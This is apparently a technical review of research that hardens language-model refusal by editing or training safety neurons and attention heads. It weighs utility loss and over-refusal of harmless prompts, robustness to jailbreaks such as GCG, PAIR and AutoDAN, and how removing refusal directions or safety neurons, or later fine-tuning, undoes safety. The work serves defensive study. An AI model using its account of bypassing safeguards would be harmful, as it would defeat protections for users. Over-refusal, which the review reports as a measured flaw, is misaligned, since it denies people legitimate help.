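$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely continuations, and a lower perplexity is better.

MT-Bench is closer to everyday use. It has 80 conversational questions, each with a follow-up, and a second language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. A refusal gets a poor grade, so the score reflects both refusals and worse answers.

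### Why safety and helpfulness conflict

Chen and colleagues attribute the conflict between safety and helpfulness to shared neurons. They had found the safety neurons with a before-and-after comparison, which they repeated using other sets of human preferences, including ones about helpfulness and reasoning. Neurons that ranked high for safety also tended to rank high for helpfulness, but the link with reasoning was much weaker.

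About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. If the safety and helpfulness lists each had 20,000 neurons, as in the main experiment, two random lists of that size from Llama 2 7B would share only about 1,100.

Chen's group tested whether helpfulness and safety need different activations from the shared neurons by copying those activations between a model trained for helpfulness and one trained for safety. The table shows the change in harm score (lower is safer), then the change in helpfulness score.

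| Activations copied | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the helpful model into the safe one | +9.7 / +9.3 | +7.4 / +7.3 | +2.8 / +2.1 |
| From the safe model into the helpful one | −12.9 / −3.5 | −11.9 / −1.1 | −8.3 / −2.9 |

Each copy improved either safety or helpfulness and worsened the other in all three models. Moving these neurons toward their safe values therefore also moves them away from their helpful values.

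The experiment probably exaggerates the conflict, though. Chen's group measured both helpfulness and safety on BeaverTails, which contains many harmful questions. A full answer to such a question is helpful but harmful, while a refusal is safe but unhelpful, so the test itself creates some of the trade-off. Repeating the experiment on harmless questions would show how much of the conflict remains. The overlap between the two lists of neurons doesn't have this problem, because it comes from separate training data.

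If helpfulness shares neurons with safety and reasoning mostly doesn't, strengthening should cause more over-refusal than loss of reasoning ability. Pan and colleagues also found less overlap when they selected utility neurons using general knowledge questions. Their safety and utility lists had 500 to 2,000 neurons each and shared at most 104, although two random lists of 2,000 would share only about nine. When they adjusted 2,000 safety neurons instead of 500, refusals of harmless Alpaca instructions rose from 1% to 7%, and the entropy of the replies fell from 6.1 to 4.3 bits. They think the overlapping neurons are the likely cause.

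But over-refusal can occur even without shared neurons, when alarming words in a harmless question activate a component that only promotes refusal.

### The three approaches side by side

The next table gives averages over all the models in each study. For clamping, it uses the larger set of neurons.

| Approach | Models | Ability | Prompts used to measure over-refusal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
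| Scaling (Chu and colleagues) | 6 | Accuracy on four benchmarks down 2.0 points | 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful | 34% → 41% |
| Clamping, gated (*Tripwire*) | 4 | MT-Bench score 6.8 → 6.7 | MT-Bench questions | 0% → 3% |
| Clamping, permanent (*Tripwire*) | 4 | MT-Bench score 6.8 → 5.6 | MT-Bench questions | 0% → 19% |
| Training (*NeST*) | 10 | MMLU 60.9% → 57.2%, ARC 74.0% → 69.1%, GSM8K 61.2% → 60.3% | 500 ordinary reasoning questions | Unknown → 0.9% |

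#### Scaling

Chu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 1.7 points, but the 24 pairs of results they publish show an average loss of 2.0. Even that figure slightly understates the loss because it includes Guanaco, which had little accuracy to lose. It scored only 34% on MMLU before strengthening, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Measure | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
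|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (points) | −1.5 | −2.8 | −2.0 | −0.2 | −4.1 | −1.6 |
| Perplexity | 10.1 → 10.9 | 11.6 → 18.4 | 9.9 → 10.9 | 10.5 → 11.7 | 9.4 → 13.0 | 13.1 → 15.9 |
| Over-refusal | 38.8% → 45.3% | 69.4% → 64.2% | 31.6% → 48.3% | 19.7% → 26.2% | 18.8% → 28.0% | 26.1% → 35.9% |

Qwen2.5 lost the most accuracy, falling from 79.2% to 71.6% on PIQA and from 74.9% to 69.5% on WinoGrande. LLaMA-2's perplexity rose by 58%, which means the typical probability it gave to the text that came next fell from about 8.6% to 5.4%. Chu's group call the increases in perplexity modest, which is fair for LLaMA-3 and Mistral but not for LLaMA-2 or Qwen2.5.

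They also call the changes in over-refusal marginal. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone would rarely move the refusal rate by more than about four percentage points, and all six changes are larger than that. Five of the six models refused more harmless prompts after the edit. Mistral refused a net 167 more, about a quarter of the prompts it used to answer. That would be a serious drawback for anyone who regularly asks about medicine, security or crime for legitimate reasons.

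Chu's group also claim that scaling makes the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, instead of causing blanket refusal. The evidence for this second claim is better. By a count of refusal phrases, Mistral refused 46% of GCG attacks before scaling and 88% after. If the edit had added the same amount to every prompt's refusal score, as in the earlier bell-curve example, refusals of harmless prompts would have risen from 32% to about 79%, but they rose only to 48%. The edit was therefore fairly selective, though perhaps less than these figures suggest, because changing the weights can also weaken attack strings made for the original model, for reasons unrelated to safety.

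LLaMA-2's lower over-refusal could be a real improvement, since the original model was notoriously cautious. But LLaMA-2 also had the largest rise in perplexity, so some of its replies may lack refusal phrases only because the text got worse. Reading a sample of the replies would show whether this happened.

Stronger edits can reduce helpfulness much more, sometimes without changing the safety rate. When Chu's group doubled the top 5% of heads instead of the top 3%, LLaMA-3 stayed just as safe, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 63.3% to 54.9%. Raising Qwen2.5's neuron factor from 1.5 to 2.0, however, made it much safer and lowered its MMLU accuracy by only 0.1 points. Chu and colleagues don't report over-refusal for either of these settings.

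#### Clamping

*Tripwire* reports in its abstract a utility loss of 0.5% to 5.3% on MT-Bench, the smallest of any defense tested. That range is for the gated form, which clamps neurons only for flagged requests. The permanent form lost 9% to 27%. In the table, each MT-Bench score is followed by the share of replies that contained refusal keywords.

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
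|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.94 / 0% | 6.60 / 0% | 7.40 / 0% | 8.23 / 0% |
| Gated clamp | 4.68 / 2.5% | 6.48 / 3.1% | 7.36 / 3.8% | 8.14 / 3.8% |
| Permanent clamp | 4.31 / 15.0% | 4.84 / 31.3% | 5.86 / 12.5% | 7.45 / 17.5% |
| DELMAN (permanent) | 4.53 / 8.8% | 5.78 / 15.0% | 6.16 / 5.0% | 7.45 / 13.1% |

DELMAN, the defense that links harmful words to safe replies, matched or beat the permanent clamp's MT-Bench score on every model and refused fewer questions, although it stopped fewer attacks. The permanent clamp reduced helpfulness less when it used the smaller set of neurons, scoring 5.10 on Llama 3.1 and refusing 8.8% of questions.

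It is possible to estimate how much of the lost score comes from refusals. Suppose a model originally scores $S$, then refuses a share $r$ of questions and answers the rest as well as before. Even if every refusal gets the lowest grade, 1, its new score is

$$S'=(1-r)\,S+r$$

For Llama 3.1 with the smaller set, the formula gives 6.11, but the measured score was 5.10. Refusals therefore explain at most a third of the loss, and the answers themselves must have become worse. The same is true of Qwen2.5 7B with the larger set, where the formula gives 6.60 and the measured score was 5.86. For the 32B model, the formula gives about 7.0, less than the measured 7.45, so some replies counted as refusals must have earned more than the minimum grade. A few may have been useful answers that contained a word such as "cannot".

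The gated clamp's small loss of helpfulness may also depend on the test. MT-Bench questions seldom look dangerous, so the detector rarely switches the clamp on. Some other detectors have flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. If *Tripwire*'s detector did the same, many people asking such questions would get replies from the clamped model. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

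#### Training

*NeST* lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points on MMLU, 4.9 on ARC and 0.9 on GSM8K. Behrouzi and colleagues call these changes minor. Gemma 2B lost noticeably more than average, while Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3 4B and Phi-4 kept their accuracy or improved slightly on some tests.

The MMLU losses are similar across methods. Scaling lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points, and Pan's learned scaling factors lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 3.6 points. Because the studies used different models, differences this small don't show that one approach preserves knowledge better than another.

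Behrouzi's group also argue that *NeST* doesn't cause over-refusal, because the benchmarks count refusals as wrong answers and accuracy mostly held up. This is weak evidence, because few exam questions resemble the requests that models refuse by mistake. DINM, for example, kept most of its MMLU accuracy while refusing 86% of ordinary instructions.

### Why the over-refusal rates cannot be ranked

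The three groups tested over-refusal on prompts of very different difficulty, so the side-by-side table doesn't establish that training causes the least over-refusal and scaling the most. Chu's group drew their prompts from *OR-Bench*, a collection built by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), who note that ordinary prompts produce very few refusals. Most over-refusal happens on borderline prompts, such as a shop owner asking which common shoplifting methods to look out for.

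To write such prompts in bulk, Cui and colleagues used a language model to generate harmful requests and rewrite each one as five harmless requests that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, and they selected about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models refused. They estimate that less than 2% of the accepted prompts are harmful, far too few to explain the high refusal rates.

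Refusal rates vary widely with the test set, even for a single unedited model. Llama 2 7B chat refused 87.4% of the hard prompts, 69.4% of the sample that Chu's group took from the full collection, and none of the MT-Bench questions. Qwen2.5 7B, which all three groups used, refused 18.8% of Chu's sample and no MT-Bench questions before any editing. It refused 28.0% of Chu's sample after scaling and 0.2% of the reasoning questions after *NeST*, but because the test sets differ, those two rates are almost useless for judging which method made it more cautious.

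The *NeST* test was also easy because its 500 questions came from Natural Reasoning, which also supplied the harmless training examples, so the model had just practiced answering about 10,000 similar questions. Behrouzi and colleagues also don't say how often the original models refused these questions. The 0.9% refusal rate shows that *NeST* doesn't make a model refuse everything, but it doesn't show how the model treats harmless questions about poisons or passwords.

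### What keyword counts miss

Most of these rates come from searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot". A judge that only checks whether a reply is safe can't replace this search, because a refusal and a good answer to a harmless question are both safe. For this reason, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses phrase matching to measure over-refusal. When the researchers tried Llama Guard 3, it usually gave lower rates than phrase matching for fine-tuned models. It gave a higher rate for a base model (3.2% compared with 0.4%), probably because base models don't use the standard refusal phrases.

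Phrase matching is often adequate for detecting blunt refusals. Cui and colleagues found that it gave refusal rates within 2.4 points of those from a GPT-4 judge on the two models for which they report figures.

A keyword filter can mistake an answer for a refusal when a refusal phrase appears later in the reply. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a manual check of 67 replies that such a filter had flagged in a study of bias. All 54 replies that began with a refusal phrase were refusals, but 4 of the other 13 were substantive answers with such a phrase in the middle. In their safety tests, Chu's group searched the whole reply for a list of keywords that includes words as common as "However". If they did the same for harmless prompts, they probably counted some answers as refusals.

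Partial refusals cause the opposite error. If the shop owner gets only general advice to install cameras, the reply doesn't answer the question but contains no refusal phrase. An edit can also change the style of refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that steering along different refusal directions can produce a statement of policy, a request for more context, or a gentle change of subject. A keyword count could therefore fall because the model refuses more politely, even if it helps no more often.

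*RefusalBench* (2026), a test with prompts about biological research, uses a finer scale: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no response. Several models vote on how to classify each reply. The refusal rate still depends on how refusal is defined, since the main experiment counts a missing response as a refusal and a supplementary one does not.

### What a fair test would report

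A fair test would measure four things on the same saved model: refusals of borderline prompts, refusals of ordinary prompts, accuracy on standard benchmarks, and safety under attack. None of the three studies reports all four. Chu and colleagues omit refusals of ordinary prompts, while *Tripwire* and *NeST* omit refusals of borderline ones. The published figures also may not all describe the same edit. Chu's saved Qwen3 model scored 69.2% on MMLU, but the same paper gives 70.3% with only the heads scaled and 67.8% with the neurons scaled as well.

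Researchers should also measure each rate on the unedited model for comparison, and the judge should recognize partial help. The test prompts should come from a source the researchers did not use to select or train the neurons.

A simple instruction to be helpful and safe would make a useful baseline, because editing a model's neurons is worthwhile only if it balances refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones better than the instruction does. When Cui and colleagues added such an instruction to GPT-3.5 Turbo, it refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts but about 55 points more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large did much better, refusing about 20 points more of the harmful prompts and 10 points more of the harmless ones. Across 32 models without the instruction, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation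 of 0.89.

The strength of each edit also matters, because almost any method seems to leave helpfulness intact when applied weakly enough. Researchers could adjust scaling, clamping and training until each blocks the same share of the same attacks, then compare how much helpfulness is lost with each. Qwen2.5 7B would be a convenient starting model, since all three groups have already worked on it.

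## How the hardened model holds up under attack and later fine-tuning

A hardened model can look safer than it is if researchers test it only with prompts made to attack the original model. Chu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of this because they ran GCG against their scaled models twice, first with strings optimized against the original models and then with new strings generated against the edited weights. They also tried PAIR and AutoDAN-HGA. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard judged safe before and after scaling.

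| Attack | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, reused strings | 80 → 99 | 56 → 95 | 45 → 95 | 13 → 54 | 29 → 93 | 56 → 100 |
| GCG, new strings | 77 → 98 | 53 → 87 | 36 → 62 | 10 → 18 | 30 → 70 | 53 → 89 |
| PAIR | 94 → 96 | 86 → 94 | 2 → 34 | 0 → 6 | 4 → 20 | 48 → 94 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 99 → 99 | 99 → 100 | 3 → 70 | 2 → 25 | 4 → 93 | 82 → 100 |

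Scaling eliminated about 80% of the unsafe replies to reused strings but only about half of those to new strings. Guanaco did worst, with 54% safe replies to reused strings and 18% to new ones, while Mistral had 95% and 62%. Scaling still improved all six models on the new strings.

Chu's group deserves credit for taking its headline average of 69.7% after scaling from this harder test, although the scores in the main table average 70.7%. The difference comes from Qwen3, which scores 89% in the main table and 83% in an appendix. The average is 69.7% only with the lower score.

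Tests with reused attack strings overstate the gain from scaling because the strings are fragile. SmoothLLM, a defense that doesn't change the model, sends it several randomly altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote. On three of the models, SmoothLLM raised the average safety rate against reused strings from 62% to 97%, while scaling raised it to 98%. If changing a few characters can stop a string from working, changing the weights may do so too, whether or not the change strengthens refusal. Scaling random heads and neurons by the same factors would show how much of the gain comes from disrupting the strings in this way.

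PAIR was the hardest of these attacks for the scaled models to resist. Qwen2.5 gave safe replies to 93% of AutoDAN prompts but only 20% of PAIR prompts. PAIR's rewording may leave little harm signal to amplify, and O'Brien's clamp was also less effective against PAIR than against GCG. But scaling can still work against rewording in some models, since it raised Qwen3's rate of safe replies under PAIR from 48% to 94%. Guanaco remained vulnerable to every attack.

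### How much the judge matters

The choice of judge greatly affects the apparent benefit of *NeST*, the method that trains shared updates for groups of neurons. Behrouzi and colleagues found that it lowered the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 1.1% with Qwen3Guard as the judge, a 98% reduction. With Llama Guard 3, the rate fell from 17.0% to 3.9%, a 77% reduction.

Llama Guard flagged fewer replies than Qwen3Guard from the original models but more from the hardened ones, so it isn't consistently more lenient. For the hardened Qwen3 4B, the attack success rate was 0.0% with Qwen3Guard and 11.0% with Llama Guard. This may be because the main test counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained no explicit refusal. If the Llama Guard test dropped this condition, a refusal that also included some harmful detail would count as a successful attack.

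The choice of judge also affects which method appears to work. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 1B appears very effective when scored by Qwen3Guard (40.5% to 2.1%) but almost useless when scored by Llama Guard (15.1% to 14.8%). *NeST* beat LoRA on all ten models with Qwen3Guard but on only six with Llama Guard.

The scaling results depend less on the judge. When Chu's group had Claude Opus 4.6 score the replies to new GCG strings, it found that scaling raised the average safety rate from 46% to 68%, close to Llama Guard's result. Individual scores still differed between the two judges by up to 13 points.

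#### The same attack can have very different strength

Tests that use the same named attack can differ greatly in strength. In the experiments by Chu and colleagues, the original LLaMA-3 gave safe replies to 99% of AutoDAN-HGA prompts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* reports that the same attack made the same model produce harmful replies 100% of the time. Both groups used a version of Llama Guard as the judge, so the difference probably lies in how they ran the attack or chose the prompts. Comparing two defenses across papers is therefore unreliable, even when the model, attack and judge appear to match.

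### Hosted models and open weights

What a defense must withstand depends on how people access the model. When the model runs on the developer's servers, outsiders can only send prompts and read replies, but if the weights are public, anyone can inspect, edit or retrain them.

Behrouzi and colleagues designed *NeST* for hosted models. They note that someone with unrestricted access to the weights can manipulate them directly, whichever method made the model safe. They also tested LLM-Fuzzer, an adaptive attack that needs only prompts and replies, by sending 20,000 queries to Phi-4. Hardening reduced the attack's success rate from 0.78% (about 156 successes) to 0.03% (about 6). This is weak evidence because the attack rarely worked on the original model, whereas 25.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts succeeded on it.

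The evaluation leaves out GCG because the attack needs the model's gradients, which a hosted service doesn't provide. But attack strings optimized on one model sometimes work on another, so a test of a hosted model should include them.

If a developer hardens an open-weight model after releasing it, anyone who prefers the original can keep using it. Hardening the model before its first release avoids this problem, but the refusal mechanism still has to survive deliberate editing.

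### Does strengthening leave safety concentrated?

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, object that strengthening a few components leaves the model dependent on them. For example, suppose a model refuses a request when its refusal signal is at least 5. Its main refusal heads contribute 6 and everything else contributes 2.

| Version | Main heads intact | Main heads at 40% strength | Main heads silenced |
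|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Main heads doubled | 14 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Other components raised from 2 to 6 | 12 | 8.4 | 6 |

Doubling the main heads helps if an attack only weakens them, but not if it disables them. Amplifying the other components helps in both cases. This limitation of doubling the main heads is therefore most serious for open-weight models, where people can disable components completely. It matters less for hosted models, unless a prompt can disable the same heads.

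Huang's group found some evidence that jailbreak prompts reduce the output of the attention heads involved in refusal. In Llama 2, several heads ranked among the 50 most important for each of the 50 harmful prompts tested, and jailbreaks lowered the combined refusal signal of the top eight. The group concludes that the attacks exploit the concentration of safety in these heads. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because any successful jailbreak has to reduce refusal somehow, and the signal would presumably fall even if refusal depended on hundreds of heads.

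### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

The same group's remedy is attention-head dropout, which randomly switches off heads while the model practices refusing. No small set of heads is always available, so the model has to learn to refuse with many different combinations. During training, the output $z_h$ of each head becomes

$$z_h'=\frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\,z_h$$

where $m_h$ is 0 with probability $\beta$ and 1 otherwise. On harmful prompts $\beta$ is 0.5, so about half the heads are off and the rest count double, which keeps the expected output the same. On harmless prompts $\beta$ is 0. The harmful examples have a weight of 0.2 in the loss and the harmless ones 0.8.

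The training data pair 256 harmful instructions and a sample of ordinary ones with the model's own replies. After training, all heads were active again. The share of harmful replies then rose much more slowly as the researchers removed heads, which suggests that more heads had learned to support refusal. The next table shows the share of harmful replies under attack, before and after training.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen | Qwen2 |
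|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-GA | 38% → 0.7% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.7% |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 71% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 21% |
| SI-GCG (a variant of GCG) | 80% → 0% | 74% → 0% | 81% → 0% | 75% → 8% |
| Adaptive (random search) | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 4% |

Over-refusal barely changed. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Llama 2's refusal rate rose from 79.1% to 81.1%, and the other three models' rates fell slightly. Scaling did worse, although it was tested on different prompts and models.

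The main comparison is with the original models, not with models trained on the same data without dropout, so it doesn't show how much the dropout contributed. It's also unclear from the experiment's description whether the attacks were optimized against the retrained models. If they weren't, the results have the same weakness as those from the reused GCG strings.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

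SafeNeuron, which Wang, Liang and colleagues published in February 2026, applies a similar idea to neurons. It finds the neurons that matter most for safety and freezes them during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Training then has to make other neurons support refusal. The figures below come from two groups that reran SafeNeuron to compare it with their own methods.

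Xie's group calls its method distributed safety alignment. It scores each MLP neuron by how much its removal should hurt refusal. Setting an activation $a$ to zero changes it by $-a$, so the refusal loss $\mathcal{L}$ should change by about

$$-a\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of −0.3 gets a score of 0.6. Removing it should raise the loss, so it supports refusal. Negative values count as zero, which keeps neurons that work against refusal from scoring highly, as they sometimes do under the removal score behind SN-Tune.

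The method switches off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout training and randomly drops 15% of the others at each step. With these neurons off, it trains the MLPs to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, then switches all the neurons back on. This is no longer a small edit, because it trains about 75% of the model's weights.

The researchers then removed important neurons from each model and counted harmful replies to 313 prompts. The table gives the results of the most severe version of this test.

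| Model | Original | Standard safety training | SafeNeuron | Distributed safety alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 78% | 58% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 81% | 18% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 7% | 7% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 87% | 41% | 22% | 1% |

SafeNeuron did clearly better than standard safety training on the Qwen models and Phi-4, but not on Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 7B. The comparison may be unfair to SafeNeuron, because Xie and colleagues used its published settings without retuning them. With their own method, Qwen2.5 7B still answered every harmless prompt after the neurons were removed, so its refusals weren't a sign of a broken model.

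However, another of their experiments suggests that most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on these examples, and only a small part from spreading. They trained Qwen2.5 7B without switching off neurons, and also with only one of the two kinds of disruption. These versions gave harmful replies to between 7% and 12% of the prompts, compared with 3% for the full method and 89% for the original model.

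The rerun also included SN-Tune, but it barely changed the intact models, so there was little strengthening to test. Qwen2.5 7B with SN-Tune gave harmful replies to 87% of the prompts after the neurons were removed, almost the same as the original, but this gives little support to the objection about concentration. The group that did the rerun is the second to find that SN-Tune didn't work as its paper reported.

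#### Many neurons can still share one direction

Spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't necessarily protect it against removal of the refusal direction. When Xie's group removed that direction from Qwen2.5 7B, the rate of harmful replies was 96% in the original model and 92% in the hardened one. The additional neurons probably write along the same direction in the residual stream, so removing it eliminates all their contributions, even though the signal can survive the loss of some neurons. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rate was 42% in the original model and only 5% in the hardened one, so training can sometimes make refusal less dependent on that direction.

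#### Finding new safety neurons during training

A list of safety neurons can go out of date while a model trains, so *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) makes a new one every 200 steps. A linear probe in each layer picks the 5% of neurons that best indicate harm. The method then trains the model to refuse both with these neurons active and with them switched off, and an extra loss term keeps its output probabilities similar in both cases. As other neurons learn to support refusal, the probe finds them and the method switches them off too.

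The method runs while a developer adapts a model to a new task. In one test, Gao's group trained Llama 3.1 8B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, applying each defense in turn.

| Attack | No defense | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| GCG | 35% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Removal of safety neurons | 89% | 22% | 4% |

Replacing the changing list with SafeNeuron's fixed one raised the last figure from 4% to 29%. Accuracy was one point lower on film reviews but seven points lower, at 58% instead of 65%, for Qwen2.5 7B trained on school mathematics.

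Gao and colleagues also prove that their method lowers an upper bound on attack success, but the proof depends on a strong assumption. Suppose a layer has $s$ safety neurons and an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability $\alpha$. If training makes a share $\rho$ of them unnecessary, the probability of exploiting at least one of the rest is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s}$$

With 100 neurons, $\alpha=0.02$ and $\rho=0.8$, this falls from 87% to 33%. The proof assumes that the attacker targets only the original safety neurons, but a real attacker could look for the neurons that took over from them. The model reportedly remained robust in tests against attackers who know the method and search again after each removal.

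Two other studies support this. *Mask2Shield* (2026) trains a model to refuse with its safety neurons switched off, and uses a second objective to keep its answers to harmless prompts complete. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that four fine-tuned models were still much better at refusing than the originals after safety neurons were removed. Removing the neurons also reduced the fine-tuned models' accuracy on harmless tasks more than the originals' accuracy, so an attacker who disabled refusal would have a less capable model.

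### What later fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning a model for ordinary uses often makes it less safe. Behrouzi and colleagues tested ten models that other developers had adapted for purposes such as medicine, finance, programming and new languages. Attacks on these models succeeded 53.8% of the time on average, compared with 44.5% for the original models. Nine of the ten had become easier to attack. The success rate rose most for a Chinese version of Phi-4-mini, from 25.7% to 58.0%. The exception was a Russian version of Llama 3.2 1B, for which the rate fell from 40.5% to 32.1%.

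They then repaired the models with *NeST*, training new updates for the neuron groups found in the original models. The average attack success rate fell to 0.8%, and no model was above 1.6%, so the neurons were still useful for refusal after other people had retrained the models. This is compatible with the finding by Gao's group that a fixed list of neurons works poorly for protecting refusal against removal. That protection requires knowing which neurons the model currently relies on, while a repair needs only some neurons that can be trained to produce refusals.

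Reusing the groups probably saves little, since finding new ones takes only one pass over the prompts and some simple probes. The repair results cover only attack success, so they don't show whether the medical model, for instance, still answered medical questions as well as before.

This experiment doesn't test whether hardening lasts, because the ten models came from versions that *NeST* had not strengthened. To test durability, researchers would have to harden a model, fine-tune it on ordinary data and then attack it again. Behrouzi's group did not do this, and Chu and colleagues say they have not studied how their edited components change under further training. A permanent scaling edit could fade if later training adjusts the same weights, or survive if the new task doesn't require changing them.

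Zhao, Zhang and colleagues designed RSN-Tune to make later training less likely to disturb the safety neurons. It is their variant of SN-Tune that leaves out foundation neurons. The drawback is that too few safety neurons remain, as they reported.

Until there is better evidence, it is safest to assume that every fine-tuned version needs a new safety test and perhaps a repair. A company that hosts all its models can do both. With open weights, the work is left to whoever does the fine-tuning, and a person who wants the model to stop refusing has no reason to repair it.

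### Larger models and use in practice

*Tripwire* and *NeST* report results on the largest models tested, with 32 and 27 billion parameters respectively. The *NeST* results show no sign that hardening works less well on larger models. The hardened Gemma 3 27B had an attack success rate of at most 0.2% across text and images, with or without step-by-step reasoning. But these models are small by current standards, and outside researchers can't run the same experiments on the leading commercial models because their developers don't publish the weights.

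Behrouzi and colleagues designed their method for companies that host models but tested it on open-weight models in the laboratory. A trial in a live service would also have to measure complaints about refused requests, attacks that develop over weeks, and the work of repeating the process for each new model version.
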